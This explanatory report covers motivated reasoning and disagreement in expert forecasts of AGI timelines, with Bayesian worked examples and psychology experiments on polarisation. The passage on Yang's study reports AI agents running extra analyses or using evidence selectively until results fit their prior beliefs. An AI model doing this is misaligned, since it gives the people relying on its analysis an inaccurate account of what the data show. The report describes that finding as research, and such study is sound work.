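# Motivated reasoning and disagreement in expert forecasts of AGI timelines

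## The dispute over AGI dates and the meaning of motivated reasoning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. No existing system is generally recognized as AGI, and in 2026 serious forecasters gave dates for its arrival from the late 2020s to about 2050. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050. People who expect AGI soon and people who expect it later often suspect each other of believing what suits them.

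A single date is shorthand for a forecaster's timeline, which is a probability distribution over the year AGI arrives, with some probability left over for the chance that it never does. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI specialists and skilled forecasters. Its median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though these results are approximate because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.

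So a person with a "2050 timeline" may still consider AGI in the 2030s a serious possibility. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the same panel's earlier forecasts on a range of AI questions and found that about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. Comparing only medians makes the dispute look wider than it is, but it is still wide. For example, Inc. Russia reported that in late 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

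The forecasters mostly read the same results, such as those from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, described how each camp interprets METR's rising curve. People who expect AGI soon extend it to the point where AI can handle month-long projects. People who expect a long wait reply that METR measured software tasks, where success is easy to check and current training methods work best. The first camp answers that coding and mathematics are the skills an AI would need to speed up AI research itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, observed that people with similar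 training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

No recognised authority can settle when AGI will arrive. Domain experts, who work on the subject of a forecast, know the systems but have little practice at forecasting. Superforecasters are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments, but the questions in those tournaments resolve within months or a few years, and most superforecasters lack technical knowledge of AI. Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for deciding which group's judgement deserves more weight. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared five kinds of expert and concluded that each had different weaknesses and none was especially reliable. Without an authority to defer to, people may be tempted to ask what those who disagree with them stand to gain.

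### Kunda's account

Motivated reasoning means searching for, weighing or recalling evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. The standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), distinguishes two goals that a person can bring to a question. People with an accuracy goal want to reach the true conclusion, whatever it is, and use the methods they think most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want to reach a particular conclusion and use the methods they think most likely to produce it.

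Accuracy goals change how people think. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, subjects who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on their first impressions, but only if they formed this expectation before seeing the evidence. But Kunda also listed biases that persisted despite both incentives and instructions to be accurate, apparently because the subjects had no better method to switch to.

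Directional goals work through ordinary hypothesis testing. Someone who wants a claim to be true asks whether it is, then searches memory for support. People tend to look for cases that fit the hypothesis they are testing, so this search finds more support than a neutral one would. The person then tries to build a justification from it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and believes the claim if they succeed. They feel objective because they can't tell that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

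The need to justify a belief also limits motivated reasoning. Kunda wrote that people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits", and strong contrary evidence often forces them to give up the belief. A forecaster who would prefer AGI to be far off cannot simply deny that models have improved, but can dwell on good examples of jobs that models still do badly. A respectable argument therefore doesn't prove that a forecast is unmotivated, since motivated reasoners set out to build one. Experts are not immune either. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan noted that motives can steer slow, deliberate analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some researchers have found motivated reasoning in expert scientists. He added that people who see it only in their opponents may be showing it themselves.

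Kunda was answering a serious objection from critics in the 1970s, who had argued that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. In their view, people drew flattering conclusions because those conclusions looked more plausible given what they already believed. In reply, Kunda cited experiments in which people freely agreed to argue against their own opinion. They usually shifted their opinion to match what they had argued, but not after taking a tranquilliser, which is hard to explain if emotion plays no part. She also argued that the critics' explanations were less simple, because they often had to assume, without evidence, that people from different backgrounds held different prior beliefs.

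Neither reply transfers well to AGI forecasts. One would require sedating forecasters to see whether their median estimates change, which nobody is going to do. Forecasters already hold different beliefs about how technology develops, and have often published them at length, so assuming such differences is reasonable here, though it looked like special pleading in the laboratory. Kunda allowed that expectation and desire might work through much the same process. In one study she cited, subjects criticised the implausible claim that caffeine may be good for health about as thoroughly as they criticised claims that threatened them. A sceptic who looks for flaws in a startling benchmark score may be protecting a view they favour, or may just be surprised.

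### Four motives

People who complain of bias in AGI forecasts tend to run four different things together.

Wishful thinking, the simplest form of motivated reasoning, is favoring a conclusion because one wants it to be true. A person who hopes that AI will cure a parent's illness has a reason to want AGI to arrive early, and a translator who hopes to keep working has a reason to want it to arrive late.

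Someone protecting a group identity may not care about the date at all, only about their standing among colleagues. A forecast of 2060 can make someone seem unserious in an office where everyone plans around 2029, and a forecast of 2029 can do the same in a university department where people regard AGI as a sales pitch. Sarma and colleagues warned that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead their members to make the same errors.

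A third motive is to defend an earlier public position. Kunda described this motive when she reinterpreted research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their conduct and beliefs clash. In her view, people in those experiments are driven by the wish to conclude that they have not been fools. People who have spent ten years calling AGI a fantasy have this wish, as do people who have told a large audience to expect it by 2027. People can resist this pressure. For example, Sarma and colleagues recorded that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025.

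Strategic reporting means stating a forecast that differs from one's private belief because doing so brings some benefit. It is not a fault of reasoning, since a person can do it after weighing the evidence flawlessly. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted *The Economist* as saying that some of the grandest claims about AI may have "at least one eye on marketing". The benefit need not be money. Tom's Guide reported that Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His admission concerns tone and does not show that he privately expects a later date than the one he gives.

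If forecasters could answer in secret and were rewarded for accuracy, a strategic reporter should give a different number from their public one, whereas a motivated reasoner would mostly repeat the public number, having come to believe it.

### Explanations without motive

Forecasts can also lie far apart when nobody wants anything except the truth. There are at least five ways for this to happen.

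Forecasters may mean different things by "AGI". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared three well-known predictions. The *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" without defining the term. Kokotajlo's 2028 date was for an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date was for a system that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the non-physical parts of their work, at no more than five times the cost. These are three different events, which explains a good part of the apparent gap, but not all of it. Hassabis also sets a high bar. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) described his "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only what people knew by 1911 must work out general relativity for itself. He still expects AGI some twenty years before the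 median expert on the Institute's panel.

Forecasters may also have different prior probabilities, meaning how likely they thought an early date was before looking at the latest results. A forecaster who starts from the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains took decades to show, will begin with a later date than one who starts from the growth in computing power used to train AI.

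Forecasters can also differ in how much they trust benchmarks and companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam relied on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI instead of METR-style charts. In his view, the company data show much shorter tasks and slower growth. He called the people behind the charts honest and competent, so he objects to the measurement, not to them. Other forecasters may trust company data less, since AI companies have an interest in how fast their progress looks.

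Professions can differ in their AGI timelines because of who enters them, even if membership changes nobody's mind. A graduate who expects AGI by 2030 has a stronger reason to join an AI company than one who expects it in 2080, so the company's staff will already have early timelines when they start.

The remaining explanation is question wording, which can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cited, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent.

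Several of these can influence the same person alongside a motive. Someone may join an AI company because they expect AGI soon, learn there to trust the company's internal results, and acquire shares whose value depends on other people expecting AGI soon too. Readers cannot tell from the resulting forecast how much each step contributed.

### Why AGI dates invite motive

Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning is weakest where evidence constrains people least, and AGI dates are close to such a case. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but no one has scored a forecast of AGI's arrival against the event. An analysis of 95 older predictions, cited by Sarma and colleagues, found that those of experts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures. Shorter-term forecasts can be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost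 everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. But a good record on next year's benchmarks still leaves much room for disagreement about the 2040s.

Loose definitions leave more room for motivated reasoning. Lee asked how anyone would grade "AGI 2027" a year later, given that its author had not said what would count as AGI. If an impressive model appears, the forecaster can claim to have been right, and a critic can dispute that by pointing to whatever the model still gets wrong.

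A forecast can help to raise money or recruit staff long before anyone can check it. Sarma and colleagues pointed out that the firms investing most in AI often make the boldest claims about timing, so the spending and the claims reinforce each other and neither independently confirms the other. They also noted that forecasts affect AI development, since optimistic ones attract funding and talent and alert regulators, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or breed complacency. Anyone who wants one of these effects therefore has a reason to skew their forecast.

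These pressures can push forecasts toward earlier or later dates. A founder who needs investors gains from predicting an early date, but a company that wants to avoid regulation may gain from predicting a late one. The same person can also have motives for both. A researcher who dreads AGI might find comfort in thinking it is decades away, but might also have built a career on warning that it is close.

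## When disagreement is a sign of bias and when it is not

Two people who want only the truth can study the same evidence and end up further apart, and this can happen in several ways. Observers often conclude that at least one person in such a disagreement is biased, but the divergence alone doesn't show this. Probability theory offers a way to check, because it describes how someone who wanted only the truth would change their mind.

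### Two forecasters and one benchmark result

The standard method for changing a probability in response to evidence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

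Suppose an enthusiast gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 60% and a sceptic gives it 5%. A new model then gets a high score on a difficult benchmark. Both agree that such a score had a 60% chance if AGI will arrive by 2030 and a 20% chance if it won't, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. The enthusiast's odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 81.8%. The sceptic's odds rise from 1/19 to 3/19, a probability of 13.6%. The gap has grown from 55 percentage points to 68, although they agreed on how strong the evidence was and both updated correctly.

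The enthusiast's odds are still 28.5 times the sceptic's. But the same likelihood ratio moves a probability by more percentage points in the middle of the scale than near the ends, and the sceptic started near an end.

The gap narrows if similar evidence keeps arriving. It is 61 points after a second independent result of the same strength, 39 after a third, and 18 after a fourth. A gap that widens over one year of news is therefore weak evidence of bias. It would be stronger evidence if the gap stayed wide through many results, but only if the two people agreed on how strong each result was, which AGI forecasters usually don't.

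### Adding a motive

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, modelled motivated reasoning by adding one more factor to Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio × motive factor

In this model, a motivated person weighs their earlier belief and the evidence as a Bayesian would, but acts as if they had also received an extra signal in favour of the answer they like. This signal multiplies the odds of that answer by a factor that depends on how much more attractive it is than the alternative, and on a number Thaler called susceptibility. When susceptibility is zero, the factor is 1 and the formula is ordinary Bayes' rule. Thaler used the model for judgements about whether a news source is truthful, but the same formula works for any claim.

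Suppose the sceptic would hate to see AGI by 2030, and this gives them a motive factor of one half. They treat the benchmark result as if its likelihood ratio were 1.5 instead of 3, so they move from 5% to 7.3% when they should have moved to 13.6%. With a motive factor of 2, the enthusiast would reach 90% instead of 81.8%.

An observer who saw the sceptic move by only two points might suspect a motive. But consider a different sceptic, who has no preference about AGI and thinks there is a 40% chance that the benchmark is contaminated, meaning that its questions leaked into the model's training data. A model that has seen the questions would have a 90% chance of a high score whether or not AGI is close. If the questions did not leak, the chances are 60% and 20% as before. The probability of a high score is then:

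- if AGI will arrive by 2030: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72
- if it will not: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

The likelihood ratio is 0.72 / 0.48 = 1.5, so this sceptic also ends up at 7.3%.

The high score also raises this sceptic's probability of benchmark contamination from 40% to 73%, because leaked questions would explain a score they otherwise find surprising. An enthusiast who also started at 40% would rise only to 58%. Both apply the same rule to the same assumptions about the test, but they now disagree about its quality as well as about AGI, which may make it look as if each trusts the evidence only when it suits them.

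A person can also reach 7.3% through a simple error. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A sceptic with this habit could treat a ratio of 3 as 1.5 without caring when AGI arrives.

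To tell these people apart, an observer would need to know more than their final estimates, such as how each would have responded to a low score and how likely each thought a high score was before anyone saw the result. Under the original assumptions, a low score has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. The assumptions behind the table are that the motivated sceptic updates fully on a low score, which is welcome news, and that the sceptic who underreacts updates too little on both welcome and unwelcome news.

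| Sceptic, starting at 5% | Chance of a high score, judged beforehand | Probability of AGI by 2030 after a high score | After a low score | Average of the two, weighted by their chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the score at face value | 22% | 13.6% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Has a motive | 22% | 7.3% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Suspects contamination | 49% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Underreacts to everything | 22% | 7.3% | 3.9% | 4.7% |

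For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the average in the last column must equal the starting probability, which is called the martingale property. Someone who expects their probability tomorrow to be 8% on average already has reason to set it at 8% today. The motivated sceptic violates this property because, if a high score is as likely as they think, they will on average end up more confident than before that AGI is far off.

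The motivated sceptic and the person who suspects contamination react to the two possible scores in almost the same way, but they differ in what they expected. Someone who suspects that the questions leaked should think a high score about as likely as not, and should say so in advance. Calling a high score unlikely, then dismissing it because of contamination once it appears, is a sign of bias, though not a conclusive one, since people sometimes think of a good objection only after they see a result.

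A later audit would also help distinguish bias from honest disagreement. If it showed that no questions had leaked, the sceptic who suspected contamination should move straight to 13.6%. A sceptic who instead keeps raising new objections starts to look motivated to keep their original answer.

### Moving in opposite directions

The enthusiast and the sceptic have so far always moved in the same direction. According to *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023), Jern, Chang and Kemp showed in 2014 that two Bayesians can also move in opposite directions after seeing the same event, which seems harder to defend. This can happen if they disagree about what causes the evidence or about which sources are reliable.

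For example, suppose an AI company spends ten times as much on training its next model as on its last one. The enthusiast sees this as a sign that investors will pay for the computing power that AGI needs, and gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. The sceptic thinks companies spend like this mostly when cheaper improvements have run out, and gives the spending a 30% chance if AGI will arrive by 2030 and a 60% chance if it won't, for a ratio of one half. The enthusiast's probability of AGI by 2030 rises from 60% to 81.8% and the sceptic's falls from 5% to 2.6%, so the gap between them widens from 55 points to 79.

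However, if the sceptic treats heavy spending as evidence against early AGI, they must treat its absence as evidence for early AGI. Had the company not raised its spending, the sceptic's estimate should have risen to 8.4% and the enthusiast's should have fallen to 42.9%, narrowing the gap to 34 points. A sceptic who lowers their estimate whether companies spend more or less is not following Bayes' rule.

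As Dorst points out, an outsider who already knows what the company will do can predict that the two will come to disagree more. The two cannot predict this themselves, because neither knows yet what the company will do.

### Learning what the other person thinks

AGI forecasters also know one another's estimates and might be expected to learn from them. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, people who know one another's probabilities cannot disagree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) summarise these conditions in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The people must be rational Bayesians with identical priors, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Their current probabilities and their rationality must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone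 knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

The theorem works because another person's probability is evidence. Suppose the enthusiast and the sceptic started at 20%. The enthusiast then privately saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 and moved to 60%, while the sceptic saw different evidence with a ratio of about 0.21 and moved to 5%. When they compare probabilities, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, even if neither describes it. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both people should multiply the original odds by both ratios, which gives 24%.

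If the enthusiast and the sceptic had started with different priors, comparing numbers would not have this effect. The enthusiast could attribute the sceptic's 5% to a low prior rather than to hidden evidence, and the sceptic could attribute the enthusiast's 60% to a high one. Bostrom and colleagues call the assumption of identical priors problematic. They add that it is hard to make people's honest probabilities common knowledge, and that disagreements often persist after a thorough briefing and joint discussion.

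When AGI forecasters keep disagreeing after years of reading each other, at least one of the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem must fail. One of the forecasters may be irrational. They may also have different priors. People who compare AI with the electrification of factories, for example, seem to have different priors from people who start from trends in computing power. Or they may doubt that the other side's published numbers are honest, which is reasonable if some people report strategically. The theorem does not show which condition has failed, though people who cite it against a stubborn opponent usually assume that the problem is irrationality.

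### When people can predict their own drift

Dorst disputes the assumption, used so far in this report, that a predictable drift in one direction is a sign of error. He starts by observing that people can often predict how their opinions will change. For example, he went to a liberal university in a city while an old friend became a bartender in a conservative town. Neither had a firm view on whether guns make people safer, but both could have predicted that they would disagree about it five years later. A graduate choosing between an AI company and a sceptical university department could make a similar prediction about their own views on AGI.

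This breaks the martingale property, so on the usual view such people are irrational. Dorst argues that they can be rational if their evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it leaves a rational person unsure how they should respond to it.

His main example is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string of letters with some blanks. The blanks can be filled to make an English word if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. Haley has seven seconds to look. If she finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, she is left wondering whether there is no word or she has missed an obvious one.

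Suppose she finds the word half the time when there is one. There is then a 1/4 chance she finds a word, 1/4 that she misses one, and 1/2 that there is none. In the usual Bayesian treatment, failing to find a word should lower her probability of heads to 1/3. Her average probability of heads afterwards is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, so there is no drift.

Dorst thinks this overlooks the fact that strings containing a word often look more word-like, which Haley may be sensitive to without being certain of what she has noticed. In his model, the rational probability of heads for her is 2/3 when she misses a real word and 1/3 when there is no word. Her average is now 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1, or about 58%, so she can expect her confidence in heads to rise before she has seen any letters. Yet her opinions under this model are never less accurate than under the usual one, and they are more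 accurate when she misses a real word.

Over many coins and puzzles, Haley would become confident that more than half the coins landed heads. Someone whose puzzles had solutions only after tails would become confident of the opposite. To get this result, Dorst has to assume that Haley forgets each string of letters but remembers how confident it left her. He also has to relax his standard of rationality, because at the start Haley would not trust the opinion she will hold at the end. He accepts that some readers will reject the relaxed standard.

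Dorst tested the idea on volunteers. Those whose puzzles had solutions when the coin landed heads ended with an average confidence in heads of 57.7%, compared with 36.3% for those whose puzzles had solutions when it landed tails. People in a comparison group saw marbles drawn from urns, which gave evidence that was sometimes weak but never ambiguous, and their confidence diverged much less. The experiment supports his claim that ambiguous evidence drives people apart, but it can't establish that they were right to diverge.

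Thinking about AGI often resembles Haley's search. Someone looking for a way current methods could lead to AGI knows when they have found a promising one, but if they find none, they may not have thought hard enough. The same is true of someone looking for an obstacle that current methods can't overcome. Each will tend to grow more confident that what they are looking for exists. Kunda described one-sided searches like these as the way motivated reasoning works. In Dorst's account, they can also polarise people who want only to be accurate.

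His critics defend the usual view. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that someone who expects a bet to be worth less than 49 cents to them in a moment should be willing to sell it for 49 cents now. Haley can reply that a bet on the coin pays out on how the coin landed, and before the search she thinks it is fair, whatever she expects to think later. But then she expects her later opinion to be too high on average and still calls that opinion rational. The main disagreement is over whether anyone can coherently do both. Dorst notes that Salow, whose 2018 work inspired his, drew the opposite lesson from the same connection. Salow argued that because ambiguity would allow people to expect their own opinions to drift, rational people must always be able to tell what their evidence supports.

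If Dorst is right, the 3.6% in the table is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seemed. A sceptic's estimate might drift downwards because they are better at spotting flaws in benchmarks than at recognising when a benchmark has none.

### Watching how people reach a conclusion

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, cites Little (2025) to show that a Bayesian and a motivated reasoner can reach exactly the same conclusion from the same reports. Yang argues that an observer has to look at the steps between the reports and the conclusion to tell them apart. Motivated reasoners can be expected to search harder when early results go against the answer they favour, and to judge a method by whether it gives that answer.

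Yang looked for these signs in AI agents, which write and run their own analyses while a computer records every command. He gave agents built on four models artificial medical records and asked them whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers stayed the same, but Yang described the exposure as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "exposure X". He had already measured the agents' beliefs about which of these was most likely to cause cancer. They reported an effect most often for alcohol, which fitted their earlier beliefs, and least often for vaccination. Tasks about election fraud and military forecasts gave the same pattern.

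Those differences alone are compatible with Bayes' rule, since an agent that already suspects alcohol is harmful needs less evidence to conclude that it is. But in the recorded steps, some agents ran more analyses or used evidence selectively until it supported the answer they expected, most clearly in the medical task. Yang called this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning.

Searching harder after an unwelcome result is also a less reliable sign of bias than Yang suggests. The sceptic who suspected contamination became more suspicious after the high score, and so had an honest reason to check it more carefully than a low one. Yang's definition is also broad, because it counts protecting an existing belief as a motive even when nobody wants the belief to be true. Observers also rarely have anything like a full record of a human forecaster's reasoning, because published arguments for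 an AGI date usually leave out the considerations that the author looked at and dropped.

Thaler gave people messages that contain no information, so he did not need to watch them think. He first asked for their median estimate of a factual quantity, such as a crime rate. A message then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their estimate. They had to judge whether the message came from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong.

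A Bayesian learns nothing about the source from this message. Their median is the point that they think the answer is equally likely to fall above or below, so a truthful source and a false one each had a 50% chance of saying "higher", and the likelihood ratio is 1. If someone who initially gave the source a 50% chance of being truthful trusts it more when it says what they would like to hear, only the motive factor can explain the increase. A factor of 2 would raise that probability to 67%.

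The design also removes most errors that don't come from motivated reasoning. People can't underreact to evidence because the messages provide none, and those who lean too heavily on their prior will do so equally after either message. Thaler found that people trusted politically welcome messages more.

Nobody can run this experiment on the date of AGI, because the experimenter has to know the answer. It could work for questions with known answers that AGI forecasters care about, such as how much faster programmers work with AI, or how a model scored on a test that few people have seen. The experimenter would still need to guess in advance which answer each person prefers. Thaler could use party loyalty for that, but a researcher's job is a weaker guide to what they hope to hear about AI.

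### Testing a record of forecasts

Observers who can't run an experiment may still have a series of one person's forecasts over time. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test for such a series that doesn't require knowing what evidence the person saw. It relies on the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something.

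The test compares how much a person's probability moves with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, so it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

The sceptic who took the benchmark score at face value can serve as a check. They had a 22% chance of moving from 5% to 13.6% and a 78% chance of moving to 2.6%, so their average squared change is 0.0021. Their uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.0475 to 0.0454. This equality follows from the martingale property and holds for any kind of evidence.

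Now suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 10%, raises it to 30% after an impressive new model, and cuts it to 15% after a disappointing one. Movement is 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.0625. Uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.1275, so its reduction is −0.0375. The forecaster has changed their mind twice and become less certain, which looks like overreacting to headlines.

But the two quantities only have to match on average, and a single path can differ greatly from the average. The sceptic, for example, became less certain when they correctly moved from 5% to 13.6%. The forecaster's path also isn't finished. If 2030 passes without AGI, their probability will fall from 15% to zero, bringing total movement to 0.085. A Bayesian who starts at 10% should average 0.09 by the time the answer is known, so the path that looked erratic would be quite ordinary. Augenblick and Rabin calculated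 that total movement would have to exceed about 1.64 to reject a single path of this kind as Bayesian with 95% confidence.

Very small changes in one forecaster's estimates are not enough to show whether that forecaster is biased. Someone who lowers their probability of AGI by 2030 by a fraction of a percentage point each month may be stubborn, or may be responding correctly to a long run of months in which AGI did not arrive.

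The test becomes useful with many forecasts. In a 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who made nearly 600,000 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events. Movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty, so as a group the volunteers changed their minds too much for what they learned. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half, which suggests a lasting habit. Random reporting errors could explain the result only if they were implausibly large.

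The test is harder to apply to AGI forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement across all paths is at least 3, which would take about 48 paths like the one above. Even then, forecasters who react to the same model releases are not independent, so 48 of them provide much less information than 48 people forecasting different events.

Many AGI forecasters also publish only a date. The test works for probabilities because they always lie between 0 and 1, which gives a scale for judging whether a change is large, but expected values have no such scale. Augenblick and Rabin proved that, without further information, any series of expected values could come from a Bayesian. A forecaster who moves from 2027 to 2045 and back to 2030 may be erratic or may have a very wide distribution, and an observer can't tell which from the dates alone. To use the test, the observer would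 need repeated answers to one fixed question, such as the probability of AGI by 2030.

Failing the test is not evidence of motive. People revise their forecasts too much when they overreact to news or forget what they knew before, and too little when they underreact or cling to their first impression. None of these errors requires a preference about the answer. Motivated people can also pass the test. A forecaster who avoids every paper from the other camp can still satisfy the equality, because a Bayesian without access to those papers would produce the same series of forecasts.

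Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests would better detect a consistent bias toward one outcome, but that these tests require knowing which outcome the person favours. An investor in AI companies probably favours early AGI, but many researchers have some motives to favour early AGI and others to favour late AGI.

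## Experiments on motivated reasoning and polarisation

Unlike observers of the AGI debate, psychologists who study motivated reasoning can choose what evidence each person sees. They mostly use political questions, where they can guess which answer a person would prefer. In these experiments, people regularly judge evidence by whether it supports the answer they prefer, but their views much less often move further apart after they read it.

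### The death penalty

In the best-known experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*) used a class survey of 151 undergraduates to pick 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, 24 in favour and 24 against. They gave each student two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one concluding that it does and the other that it doesn't.

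Each student first read a card that gave only the result of one study, and reported how far it had changed their view on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's method and what critics had said about it, rated its quality, explained their ratings in writing, and reported again how far their view had changed. Then they repeated these steps with the other study.

Lord and colleagues had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one of which found a deterrent effect. Supporters rated that study as better conducted than the other by 3.1 points, while opponents rated it as worse by 1.8 points, a pattern Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

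The students at first reported shifting towards unwelcome results. After reading only the result card, supporters reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty when the study found no deterrence, and opponents reported moving 0.4 points in favour when it found some. They reported moving the other way once they had read the details and the criticism. This fits Kunda's view that people can believe what they want only if they can justify it, since the critics had given the students a justification. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) observed a similar process in two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and so judged them to be weaker.

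Later researchers accepted that people judge evidence this way but doubted that it had made the students' views more polarised. The students had estimated their own change of view, and people who have just written an essay defending their position may feel that they hold it more strongly. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation when people reported their own change of view. But Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, noted that no replication had found it when researchers compared people's views before and after the experiment.

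Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, pointed out that "polarisation" can mean either that someone with a moderate view becomes extreme or that someone with no view forms a moderate one. They regarded only the first as genuine polarisation, and found that it occurred infrequently after people read mixed evidence.

### Adding a comparison group

Guess and Coppock thought the original experiment had a more basic fault. Every student saw the same mixed evidence, so without a comparison group nobody could tell what effect it had. They repeated the experiment online with updated versions of the original materials, but randomly assigned people to one of six pairs of reports. Some people read two reports in favour of deterrence, some read two against, and others read inconclusive reports or a mixture. The later *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* reports 686 participants.

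The 118 people who read one report from each side, as the students in 1979 had, gave similar answers. Supporters said they had moved 2.6 points in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points against it. But when the randomly assigned groups were compared, people who had read two reports in favour of deterrence believed in it about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who had read two reports against it. The difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents. Support for the death penalty itself changed in the direction of the evidence for both, but by less, about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

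People can rate an unwelcome study as poor and still change their views because of it. A sceptic who lists the faults of an AI benchmark may have moved their AGI forecast earlier because of it without saying so, and their criticism alone doesn't show whether they have.

Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments to look for backlash, in which people shown evidence against their view come to hold it more strongly. One surveyed 2,122 Americans on gun control shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Most views hardly changed, but people who favoured stricter gun laws became about 8 percentage points less likely to support them after seeing evidence that such laws don't work. In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Compared with watching one video from each side, watching two in favour of raising it increased the minimum wage people wanted by $0.60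 to $1.51, depending on their initial position, and watching two against lowered it by $0.70 to $1.70.

Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. These are group averages, so a few people may still have moved against the evidence. There was a slight hint of this in the minimum wage experiment, where people who watched one particular pair of opposing videos gave more widely spread answers than people who watched neutral videos. Guess and Coppock noted that the wider spread could also occur if everyone moved with the evidence but some moved further than others.

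Other research had suggested that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. In one experiment, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter tested for this effect on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no correction that backfired.

### Nanotechnology

The experiment closest to AI in subject is about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Polls at the time of the experiment showed that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it, and some researchers expected others to like it too as they learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this prediction on 1,862 Americans in December 2006.

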